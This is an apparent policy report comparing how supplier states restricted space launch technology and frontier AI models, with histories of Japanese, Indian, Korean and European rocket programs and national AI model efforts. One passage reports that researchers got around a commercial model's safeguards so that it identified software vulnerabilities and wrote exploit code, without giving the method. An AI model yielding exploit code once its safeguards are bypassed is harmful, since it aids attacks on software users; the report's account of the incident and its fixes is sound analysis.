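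RADARSAT-2 is a Canadian radar satellite that can image the ground through cloud and darkness. NASA had launched its predecessor without charge in 1995 in return for a share of the images, but declined to do the same for RADARSAT-2, which a private company would own and which would show details as small as three metres. American officials worried about competition with American image sellers and about who might buy such sharp images. Delays over export licences then led the company to replace an American satellite platform with an Italian one.

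In June 2000 Canada signed an agreement with the United States on controlling commercial imaging satellites, and passed a law on the subject in 2005. RADARSAT-2 finally flew in December 2007, on a Russian Soyuz rocket from Kazakhstan. The United States never stopped the project, but Canada, a close ally, lost a free launch, changed its supplier and accepted rules about who could see the images.

In September 2022 the United Arab Emirates agreed with China to send a small rover to the Moon on Chang'e 7, a Chinese mission planned for 2026. The South China Morning Post reported the following March that American arms-export rules had blocked the plan, because the rover contained American parts and the rules forbid sending such parts to China, even for launch. The UAE later booked a place on a lander from Firefly, an American company. The account of the refusal rests on press reporting, but the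 rule is well established. A country that hopes to play suppliers off against each other may find that using one supplier's parts rules out launching on another's rocket.

Russia cut off launches more abruptly than any other supplier. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its space agency, Roscosmos, responded to European sanctions by halting Soyuz launches from French Guiana and calling its staff home. OneWeb, a satellite-internet company partly owned by the British government, had 36 satellites waiting on a Soyuz in Kazakhstan. Roscosmos demanded a guarantee against military use and told Britain to sell its shares. Britain refused, OneWeb called off its launches, and the satellites stayed in Kazakhstan. The company wrote off about $229 million.

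OneWeb resumed launching that October on an Indian rocket and later used American ones too. The European Space Agency moved its Euclid telescope to a SpaceX rocket, and some of Europe's navigation satellites followed. All of them had relied on Soyuz, which had given Canada an alternative in 2007 but was no longer available to them. Europe's last Ariane 5 rockets were already assigned to other payloads, and Ariane 6 was late.

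### The diffusion rule of 2025

The United States began its AI controls with chips, and in January 2025 the departing Biden administration extended them to models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the framework's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies had preferential access to chips, countries under arms embargoes had almost none, and all others faced caps on the computing power they could import.

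The rule spared only the allies on its list. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were in the middle tier, and some countries in that tier objected strongly. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that officials had promised a replacement, possibly a stricter licensing system with no tiers. Woodward and Rogoyski found that no replacement had followed.

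The repeal freed middle powers from the caps but also removed the only published list of favoured allies. The laws behind the rule stayed in force, so the Commerce Department could still restrict AI exports, now without saying in advance who would be exempt.

### The directive of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The order stated that it created no mandatory licence. At about the same time, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al.).

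On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* reports that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed controls on both models for every location outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it. These included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not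 reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

Amazon researchers had prompted the directive by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the directive denied foreign attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

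The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the government regulate remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the government lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

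Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. The approved organisations that Anthropic named that day were American and operated or defended critical infrastructure.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its wider group of American and foreign partners.

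The precedent mattered more than the practical damage, which was limited because Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Still, Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of their work, and that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

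Observers still disagree about the motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether the directive was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company that the administration disliked. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. If hostility to Anthropic explains the directive, the company's foreign customers were not the target, and their governments could not have protected them by being good allies.

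### Access since July

OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order. It had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, but began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes how the company got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center calls the arrangement a licensing system in effect, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

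The system is still formally voluntary. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a government review of up to thirty days that focuses on cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. By September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy was suing to enforce its request for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

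The most important uncertainty for middle powers is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raised in October in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces are one critic's view. But the secrecy is a problem whatever the administration's motives. In the 1970s European governments could at least argue over the wording of Washington's letters, whereas an ally today cannot check whether it meets the conditions for access.

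As part of its return to the market, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings about ways to bypass those safeguards, and a large allocation of compute for government testing. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian website, reports that Lutnick's letter allowed the controls to return if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. This matches Axios' report in July that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access.

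The restrictions also applied to the foreign institutes that test models for safety. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that cutting off allies and these institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a crisis that would cross borders anyway, such as a financial crash caused by AI.

### Which motives led to refusal, and whether allies were spared

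| Case | What the supplier state did | Likely motive | Treatment of allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket technology for France, from 1964 | Restricted it | Weapons | Aimed at an ally |
| Symphonie, 1968–1974 | Launched it, but barred commercial use | Trade and control of Intelsat | Aimed at allies |
| RADARSAT-2, from the late 1990s | Declined a free launch and delayed parts | Trade and security | Aimed at an ally |
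| UAE rover, 2023 | Barred American parts from a Chinese mission | Weapons | Applied to a partner |
| Soyuz, 2022 | Stopped launches or attached political demands | War | Aimed at opponents |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Set limits that it never enforced | Weapons | Spared eighteen allies |
| Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Cut off all foreigners | Cyberattack, though critics suspect hostility to Anthropic | Spared none at first |

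Fear of weapons led to the firmest refusals, which in space mostly concerned technology rather than launches. The United States could restrict rocket know-how to France and still launch French satellites, because a launch taught the customer very little about the rocket. Washington also pressed Russia in the 1990s to withhold cryogenic engine technology from India. With AI in June 2026, the dangerous capability was in the service customers used, so officials could restrict it only by restricting the service.

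When suppliers acted out of commercial rivalry, they more often set conditions than refused. This hurt allies most, because they were the countries able to build competing products. Trade is not the main motive in any AI case in the table, possibly because no middle power yet sells a model that threatens American companies. A successful joint frontier project could change that.

War cut off access faster and more completely than any other cause. It is also the easiest to anticipate, although Europe kept booking Soyuz launches for years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

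These motives often overlap. RADARSAT-2 worried both American companies and security officials, and a government that wants to protect an industry has good reason to cite security. The table includes only disputes, so it shows the reasons for refusals but not how common they were. Refusals were rare in space. In AI, Washington had let American companies sell earlier models to its allies without a comparable order, and the shutdown of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks.

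An alliance with the supplier helped a country most when its purpose was scientific or military. It helped much less with commercial satellites, and in June 2026 it brought no visible benefit to ordinary users of Fable. Foreign customers all lost and regained access on the same dates, whether or not their governments were American allies.

In NSAM 338, an otherwise strict 1965 policy, Washington wrote an exception for allies' security needs before any crisis, and it later launched British military satellites. An ally could ask for a similar written exception for AI, which might keep models running in defence ministries and perhaps power grids during a cutoff. It would do little for the ally's commercial exporters, who would be in much the same position as Symphonie's owners.

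## Whether borrowed technology led to independent capability

A country that starts with foreign technology may learn to do without it, or may keep buying it. Leicht's plan for an allied frontier AI project depends on the first outcome. Among the space programs that once faced this uncertainty, Japan, India and South Korea used foreign rocket technology and now build launchers they can fly without a supplier state's consent. Brazil tried for more than thirty years and never reached orbit, and Britain gave up after reaching orbit once.

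### Japan's licensed Delta and its successors

Japan reached orbit before American help made any difference. In February 1970, a University of Tokyo institute launched Ohsumi, a 24-kilogram satellite, on a Lambda rocket, and Japan became the fourth country to orbit a satellite with its own rocket. But communications and weather satellites were many times heavier and had to reach geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite appears to stay over one spot on Earth.

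Japan had planned larger rockets of its own, called Q and N. Watanabe (2016), in *Japan's Participation in the U.S. Space Shuttle Program*, concludes that the country turned to American technology mainly to save time and money. The university's small rockets had also failed three times in a row in the late 1960s. According to Krige, Callahan and Maharaj (2013), in *NASA and the Politics of Delta Launch Vehicle Technology Transfer to Japan*, these failures helped a rival group that was willing to build rockets with American assistance.

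The United States and Japan agreed on the terms in July 1969. Under the text in JAXA's *The exchange of notes in concerning the Cooperation Space Exploitation* (1969), the United States would let its companies supply unclassified technology up to the level of the Thor-Delta, a medium-sized American launcher. This included parts and information on design, testing and manufacture, although the United States could, in exceptional cases, export a finished part without sharing its design. The agreement excluded re-entry technology, which a missile needs to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere. Japan promised to use what it received peacefully, and not to pass on the technology, or rockets made with it, unless both governments agreed.

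In October 1970 Japan dropped its own design for a large rocket and began work on the N-I, which was close to a Delta made in Japan. According to Forsyth's *N-I, N-II, and H-I*, Mitsubishi built the first stage, Ishikawajima-Harima its main engine and Nissan its boosters, all under American licences. The second-stage engine was a Japanese design, but its steering engines needed another licence, and the nose cone came from the United States. The N-I first flew on 9 September 1975. On its third flight, in February 1977, less than eight years after the agreement, Japan became the third country to launch its own satellite into geostationary orbit, after the United States and the Soviet Union.

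Two weeks after the first N-I flight, the United States limited its help to Japan. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 306*, Kissinger (1975) told the agencies that President Ford would favourably consider exports of launcher technology only up to the level of the Delta rocket flying in 1969. Guidance technology was now excluded, as well as re-entry technology, and satellite technology was limited to what had been in orbit in 1969. Japan could ask for more, but the United States would judge the request under its general policy for foreign countries or require a new agreement. Japan also needed American approval before launching satellites for anyone else. Ford expected Japan to dislike this condition, and asked the State Department and NASA to explain it tactfully.

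Japan responded by negotiating for more technology while it developed its own. The two governments revised the 1969 notes in 1976 and 1980. *Japanese Space Policy during the 1970s* (Watanabe, 2011) describes the agreements as both speeding up and restricting Japanese development. The N-II, which flew from 1981 to 1987, could carry almost three times as much as the N-I but relied even more heavily on American technology. Its second stage used an American-designed engine in place of the Japanese one. Because of export rules, many components of both rockets arrived already assembled, so Japanese engineers could learn less from them.

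The next rocket, the H-I, kept the licensed first stage and boosters but had a new second stage, with Japanese inertial guidance and a Japanese engine that burned liquid hydrogen. Japan could not get either technology from the United States under the 1975 limits, because Washington had excluded guidance and no Delta of 1969 used liquid hydrogen. *The Global Commercial Space Launch Industry* (Pekkanen, 2001) estimates that equipment designed and built in Japan made up about 84 percent of the H-I. Copying a proven design gave Japan reliability as well as speed, and none of the fifteen N rockets or nine H-I rockets failed, a record that few countries have matched with their first large launchers.

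The H-II, which first flew in February 1994, was entirely Japanese. Twenty-five years after the exchange of notes, Japan could launch a large satellite for any customer, but few wanted to pay for it. Pekkanen puts the price at $165–170 million a launch, when Europe's Ariane 4 cost $65–125 million. The H-II carried only Japanese government payloads, and it was not guaranteed all of those. In 1990, under threat of American trade sanctions, Japan had agreed to open its purchases of non-research satellites to foreign competition, and Mitsubishi and its partners expected buyers to choose cheaper foreign launches too.

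Japan's H-II rocket left a satellite in the wrong orbit in 1998, and controllers had to destroy another H-II in flight in November 1999. Japan then scrapped the rocket. The American satellite maker Hughes had ordered ten launches on its cheaper successor, the H-IIA, for about $1 billion, but cancelled them in May 2000 because it no longer trusted Japanese rockets. Independence gave the Japanese state dependable access to orbit but little business. The H-IIA flew fifty times between 2001 and 2025 with a single failure, and most of its payloads belonged to the Japanese government, including reconnaissance satellites, though it also launched the UAE's Mars probe in 2020.

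### India's French and Russian engines

India relied on more countries than Japan did. It opened its first launch site in 1963 with American rockets, France licensed a small research rocket to it, and the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1975. In 1980 India launched a satellite itself on the SLV-3, a small solid-fuelled rocket. It needed foreign help again for the larger liquid-fuelled engines that heavier satellites required.

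The first of these was the French Viking, which also powered the early Ariane rockets. In 1974 the engine's manufacturer agreed to share the technology. India Environment Portal's *Countdown to self reliance* explains that India provided engineering help and parts in return. About 35 engineers from India's space agency, ISRO, put 100 man-years of work into the Viking in France, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. They learned how to develop the engine by helping to do it, and could not have learned this from drawings.

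India built its own version, the Vikas, and used it in the PSLV launcher, which first reached orbit in October 1994. The engine is still in service, and two power the core of the LVM3, the Indian rocket OneWeb turned to after Russia withdrew its launches in 2022.

An ISRO group had been developing an engine that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, but ISRO's leaders set it aside in favour of the licensed Viking because the Viking was a safer use of scarce staff. Frontline argues that India would have mastered liquid-hydrogen engines much sooner if it had kept the project, since engineers would have had practice with very cold propellants. That is plausible, but the project could also have failed, leaving the PSLV without an engine.

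By the late 1980s India wanted a cryogenic upper stage, one that burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, to lift communications satellites to geostationary orbit. France offered its engine for 10 billion rupees, according to CLAWS, an Indian defence think tank, but the Indian government found this far too expensive. In January 1991 ISRO instead signed a 2.35 billion rupee contract with the Soviet agency Glavkosmos for seven engines and the technology to make more.

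The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal conflicted with the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to restrict exports that could help others build missiles. One ISRO official, S. Chandrashekhar, had warned that US law made sanctions inevitable and that Moscow was too weak to resist American pressure, but nobody at ISRO would listen, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). The United States imposed two years of sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos in May 1992, and a year later Russia withdrew from the technology transfer. The Wire, an Indian news site, disputes the military reason for opposing the deal, because a cryogenic rocket takes days to prepare and would make a poor weapon.

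India still got finished hardware. The Wire lists two mock-ups, four flight-ready engines and an option on three more for $9 million. India used the Russian engines to start flying its new rocket, the GSLV, in 2001, but ISRO did not learn from them how to build its own engine. ISRO had therefore begun a project in April 1994 to reproduce the Russian design. The Hindu reports that ISRO gave the impression at the time that it already had much of the technology.

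An Indian cryogenic stage failed on its first flight in April 2010. The next attempt, on 5 January 2014, put a communications satellite into orbit (ISRO, *GSLV-D5/GSAT-14*, 2014). According to Frontline's *Russian route*, the engine and stage still followed the Russian ones completely.

The American intervention that blocked the transfer probably delayed India by years, but not by the full twenty. Twenty years also passed between the Viking agreement and the PSLV's first success, even though that supplier cooperated fully. Some of that time went into the rest of the rocket, since India had test-fired its version of the Viking by 1985.

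The new stage reduced India's dependence but did not end it. Business Standard's *GSLV-D5 launch puts India in 'cryo club'* notes that India had been paying foreign companies large sums to launch satellites of more than three tonnes. The satellite in the 2014 flight weighed about two tonnes, and India was still buying launches for its heaviest satellites in 2024. In March 2026 it was also considering buying or licensing Russia's RD-191 engine because its own equivalent was not ready. The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO's semi-cryogenic rocket engines* (2026) presents the argument that waiting up to ten more years would lose India too much business. The RD-191 burns kerosene with liquid oxygen, like the engine that ISRO set aside in favor of the Viking.

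### South Korea's sealed first stage

South Korea received more hardware than India but less knowledge. In 2004 it hired the Russian company Khrunichev to help with its first launcher, Naro. Korean officials had hoped to learn how to make the first stage, but a safeguards agreement in 2006 ruled that out. Russia delivered the stage fully assembled, and Russian staff looked after it. Korean engineers built the small solid-fuelled second stage and the launch site.

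Naro failed in 2009 and 2010 and reached orbit in January 2013. The program cost about 500 billion won and left South Korea with a rocket it could not build again without Russia.

The government had already approved a replacement, Nuri, in 2010, before Naro had flown successfully, and eventually spent nearly 2 trillion won on it. Korean engineers developed the main engine themselves, which took repeated redesigns to stop the burning fuel from pulsing violently. Nuri put satellites into orbit in June 2022, on its second flight. Naro had given South Korea practice in assembling and launching a large rocket, but Russia had taught it very little about the engine, which was the hardest part of Nuri.

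Nuri can carry about 1.5 tonnes to a typical Earth-observation orbit, at a much higher price per kilogram than SpaceX charges. South Korea used SpaceX to launch its first Moon probe six weeks after Nuri's success, and later to launch its reconnaissance satellites. Like Japan, it can now launch some satellites itself if nobody else will.

### Brazil's VLS and Britain's Black Arrow

Brazil set out around 1980 to develop its own satellites, launch site and launcher, the VLS. It had built research rockets since the 1960s, but money was always short, and from 1987 the missile-control agreement made foreign parts and advice harder to get. The first flight, planned for 1989, took place in November 1997 and failed when one of the four first-stage motors did not light. The second flight failed in 1999. In August 2003 a motor ignited by accident on the launch pad and killed 21 people. The official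 inquiry found long-standing shortages of money and staff. Brazil cancelled the rocket in 2016.

Britain had an easier time technically. It started Black Arrow in 1964, using its own engines and its experience with the Black Knight research rocket. In July 1971 the government cancelled the program because it expected American launches to be cheaper, but it let engineers fly a rocket they had already built, which put the satellite Prospero into orbit that October. The whole program cost only about £9 million. Britain's next satellite of the kind flew on an American Scout rocket in 1974.

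| Program | What foreigners supplied | What they withheld | Time to an independent launcher | Cost | What the launcher was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Licences and parts for a Delta-class rocket | Re-entry, guidance and newer technology | 25 years for a large one (1969–1994) | About 270 billion yen for the H-II | Dependable launches for the state, few foreign customers |
| India | Viking technology and finished Russian engines | How to make a cryogenic engine | 20 years from the Viking deal to the PSLV, and 20 more to an Indian cryogenic stage | Engineers' labour for the Viking; 2.35 billion rupees for the original Russian contract | Cheap launches, including some for foreigners |
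| South Korea | A complete first stage | How to make it | 18 years (2004–2022) | About 2.5 trillion won for both rockets | Launches for lighter state satellites |
| Brazil | Limited parts and advice | Much missile-related technology | None in about 36 years | Low and irregular funding | Nothing reached orbit |
| Britain | Little that Black Arrow used | Nothing decisive | 7 years (1964–1971) | About £9 million | One satellite |

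### Why some programs succeeded

The clearest difference between the programs that gained independent capability and those that didn't is how long their governments kept paying. Japan paid for H-II launches that were too expensive to attract other customers. India spent two decades on a single upper stage, and South Korea funded Nuri while Naro was still failing. Brazil kept its program going but underfunded it. Britain had the skill but cancelled its program shortly before its rocket reached orbit.

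Previous experience helped, but a lack of it does not explain the failures, because Brazil and Britain had experience too. The form of foreign help seems to have affected speed and reliability more than the final result. Japan's licences and India's work in France led to engines that worked well. South Korea bought a stage it was not allowed to study and later reached orbit on its own, although it had to develop the engine it needed from a much lower starting point.

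Refusals pushed all three successful countries to do more themselves. Japan developed the technology that the 1975 policy withheld, and India began its cryogenic project within a year of Russia's withdrawal. That doesn't mean refusal benefits the recipient. Japan had wanted its own rockets from the start, and nobody knows whether a more generous American policy would have produced the H-II sooner or led Japan to keep buying parts.

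Five countries are too few to show whether success came from patience, from money or cheap engineers, or from substantial foreign help, because the successful countries had all three. Suppliers also chose whom to help. Watanabe finds that the United States used both cooperation and export controls to steer Japan's rocket development, so Japan's existing ability was part of the reason it got an offer. Countries with far less open access to foreign technology have also built launchers, including Israel in 1988, Iran in 2009 and North Korea in 2012, so foreign help was not essential. Brazil's experience suggests that a country can also fail for reasons unrelated to how much help it gets.

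Even the countries that succeeded needed about two decades to go from a foreign design or a foreign stage to a large launcher of their own, and their first one was usually more expensive or less capable than what they could buy.

### National AI models since 2023

National AI programs are much younger. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), as updated in August, covers 67 countries, excluding the United States and China. Many of the efforts are small, and two-fifths of the countries have only one project. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed government funding, though CNAS warns that this total mixes announced plans with money already spent.

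The closest counterpart to an independent launcher is a model trained from scratch, starting with random parameters. The alternative is to adapt a foreign open-weight model by training it further. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by one of the index's creators, reports that 40 of the model projects in the index had disclosed their method as of January 2026. Of these, 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted existing weights and 4 did both.

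A growing share of model projects train from scratch. The index listed 21 such projects in June, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. They now make up about 40 percent of all model projects, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), which attributes the growth to fear of being cut off. All these models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

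| Country | Trained from scratch | Adapted from foreign weights |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A.X K1 and the other surviving entries in the national contest | Part of Naver's entry, from Alibaba's Qwen |
| Japan | LLM-jp-3, from the National Institute of Informatics | Swallow, from Meta's Llama |
| India | Param2 and Sarvam's 2026 models | Sarvam-M, from Mistral |
| UAE | Falcon and K2-V2 | The first K2-Think, from Qwen 2.5 |
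| France | Mistral's models | None among Mistral's main models |

#### South Korea's contest

South Korea has run the most revealing test of whether borrowed technology leads to independent capability. In 2025 its science ministry selected five teams to develop national AI models, aiming for about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. It planned to eliminate some of the teams about every six months.

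The ministry also enforced a strict definition of independence. A team could use an open-source design, but had to reset the weights and train them again on its own data. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated the teams of NC AI and the internet company Naver (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). According to The Asia Business Daily, only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. Naver failed because it had used an unmodified Qwen encoder, a component that turns images or sound into a form the main model can process. Naver replied that it had an encoder of its own. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, notes in Naver's defence that the encoders were separate neural networks from the language model.

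The rule is an imperfect test of autonomy, because Naver could have kept using an encoder it had already downloaded even if Alibaba never released another, while every team needed more American chips to train its next model. But a team that borrows weights does not practise training its own, and practice was a large part of what Japan and India gained from their engine licences.

Four teams submitted models for the second round in August. The startup Motif, which had joined to fill a vacant place, scored 47 on an index of benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry ranked Motif's model tenth in the world and called it the best from any country outside the United States and China, which would put it ahead of France's Mistral.

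The ministry then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, with 35 for expert opinion and 25 for users' experience, and officials thought Motif's model was less useful in practice. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that SK Telecom got credit for large commercial deployments and LG for reliability and risk management. Motif objected, but the same three rivals were still the only teams left in October. A government that wants its ministries to use a model has reason to reward usefulness, but here that meant dropping the team with the strongest benchmark results.

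The contest also suggests that a competent model need not be very expensive. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, the training cost at most about $8 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. SemiAnalysis concludes from the Korean results that training a decent model from scratch may cost less than most people think. The teams that advanced in August were to share about 1,000 newer Nvidia chips from the government.

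In August the vice-minister in charge of South Korea's sovereign model project said the gap with the world's best models had narrowed since the contest's first round. But by October the government accepted that rapid progress, especially Anthropic's Mythos, had put the original target further out of reach. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the government would continue the contest, with two winners due in February, but add a separate frontier program from March 2027.

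Korea's new program has a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Participating companies must match the government's investment. The aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models, a lower target than the American frontier but still a demanding one. Leicht's project would have about 300 times as many chips, though older and weaker ones.

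#### Other national programs

India followed something like Japan's path from licensed parts to its own designs, but much faster. The Bangalore company Sarvam adapted a Mistral model in 2025 and presented models it had trained from scratch at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026. BharatGen, a government-funded university consortium, presented its own model, Param2, at the same event.

The UAE has alternated between training its own base models and adapting a foreign one. It trained its Falcon models from scratch as early as 2023, then built K2-Think, a model for step-by-step reasoning, on the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 in September 2025. The next version of K2-Think used a base model that developers in Abu Dhabi had trained themselves. Adapting Qwen let them work on reasoning without first paying for a new base model, and apparently did not stop them from replacing Qwen later.

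Japan has pursued both methods at once. Its LLM-jp-3 model had 172 billion parameters, which was large for a public research project, but the developers compared it with GPT-3.5, an American model that was already two years old when they finished in late 2024. Consensus Drift nevertheless lists Japan, along with India, Germany and South Korea, among the countries whose from-scratch projects aim for the frontier.

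The founders of France's Mistral had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta and brought much of the necessary skill with them, somewhat as ISRO's engineers brought it home from France. The governments of Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland, among others, have since used Mistral's open weights as a starting point. But the index recorded no new project of this kind between February and the end of 2025, a period when European governments were increasingly training models from scratch. Morocco has since hired Mistral to develop models in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

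All of these programs still depend on foreign hardware. Nvidia supplies most of the chips and is now also involved in making models. Mistral and Sarvam are founding members of its Nemotron Coalition, whose members share research, data and compute to develop open models. NAVER Cloud (2026) announced in June that it was joining too, five months after losing its place in the Korean contest. Members could learn a good deal from the coalition, as India did from the Viking partnership, but it also gives them another reason to stay with Nvidia.

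The models' practical value is easier to show in small public uses than in open competition. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A government can justify such a model much as Japan justified the H-II, as something it controls and will use itself, but private companies have no such reason to accept a weaker product. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects even South Korea's public institutions to abandon the national models if its new frontier program succeeds.

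## Whether countries built together what none could build alone

Japan, India and South Korea each paid for their own rockets, while European governments twice shared the cost of developing one. Their first launcher, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit, but their second, Ariane, came to dominate the commercial launch market. Mostly the same countries took part in both, so differences in national wealth or skill can't explain the contrast.

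### A rocket in national pieces

The first stage of the Europa rocket was a British missile called Blue Streak, which Britain had given up as a weapon in April 1960 after spending some £60 million on it. Krige and Russo (1994), in *Reflections on Europe in Space*, trace the joint project to Harold Macmillan's government, which wanted to get some use out of that money and to show that Britain would be a reliable member of the Common Market. In 1962 seven countries signed a treaty to create the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). France would build the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy would supply a test satellite, Belgium a guidance station, the Netherlands the radio links for flight data, and Australia the launch site.

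Each government kept control of its own part of the rocket and placed the contracts with its own firms. ELDO's staff could coordinate the firms but had little power to overrule them. Edoardo Amaldi, an Italian physicist who had helped found CERN, warned in December 1961 that stages and a satellite from four countries would be hard to match, and that the rocket would be out of date by the time it was ready. He turned out to be right, though other experts supported the project at the time.

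The Spectator (1970) wrote of ELDO's "impeccable history of total failure". The French second stage failed on both of its first live flights, in August and December 1967. In November 1968, on ELDO's first attempt to orbit a satellite, the German third stage shut down early. It failed again in July 1969. On the third attempt, in 1970, the satellite's protective cover did not come off.

*The Europa syndrome* (Barensky 2006) argues that the parts of the rocket each worked correctly and failed only in combination. This understates the faults of the French and German stages, but it fits the last flight well. That flight, of an improved version called Europa II, took off from French Guiana on 5 November 1971. After a little over two minutes the guidance computer stopped, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

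Robert Aubinière, who was leaving the French space agency, CNES, to run ELDO, led the inquiry. Krige and Russo describe its findings in *A History of the European Space Agency* (2000). Two German firms had each built half of the third stage's electrical system, and the wiring between the halves broke elementary rules about keeping signals apart from power supplies. Neither the firm responsible for the whole stage nor ELDO had dealt with the problem. The guidance computer was a prototype from a fighter aircraft program that had since replaced it. Contractors tended to treat ELDO's staff as bureaucrats rather than as engineers with authority over the design.

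Yet the inquiry thought Europa II could still fly successfully if ELDO's headquarters got full technical control and another 21 to 27 million accounting units (each worth about a dollar until 1971). This is the best evidence that ELDO's main weakness was its organisation. Europe had engineers who could build the parts, but nobody was responsible for making sure the parts worked together.

By then governments were losing patience with the cost, which grew to almost four times the original estimate. In 1966 they had capped the program at 626 million units, but two years later a working group expected it to need 710 to 770 million. Britain, now under Harold Wilson, refused to pay any of the excess. It argued that the launcher had no worthwhile economic use in sight and would surely cost more than American rockets.

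Britain's doubts were especially damaging because it made the first stage, Blue Streak, and would guarantee it for only a limited number of years. The other members had no replacement, so the joint project had left them newly dependent on Britain.

Saving money was hard too. A 1968 austerity plan fell mainly on Italy's satellite and Belgium's tracking work, and both countries demanded compensation. They had joined largely to get that work for their industries, so a cut that made sense for the program could remove a member's reason for paying into it.

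Europa III, ELDO's planned successor to Europa II, would have cost about 565 million units, and ministers dropped it in December 1972. The following April, France and West Germany agreed to stop Europa II as well, when the next rocket was already on its way to French Guiana.

### The bargain behind Ariane

ELDO's founders had no particular customer in mind for their rocket, but by the early 1970s there was an obvious use for one in launching communications satellites. *Europeanization of Space* (Venditti, 2019) finds that the case for Ariane grew out of the difficulty of competing with the United States in that field, and American conditions on Symphonie had made that difficulty clear.

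CNES proposed a simpler rocket than Europa III. It would keep the planned first stage, add a second stage with a single Viking engine, and use liquid hydrogen only in a small third stage, whose engine was already well into development. CNES estimated the cost at 1.7 billion francs before contingencies, compared with over 3 billion for Europa III.

In December 1972 France offered to pay for most of this rocket and bear the development risks. In return, its partners would contribute about 40 percent, give the rocket priority over foreign ones and accept CNES as manager. West Germany was more interested in Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the American Space Shuttle. Britain wanted Marots, a satellite for ships. None of the three could raise enough money for its preferred project without the other two, so ministers negotiated all three together.

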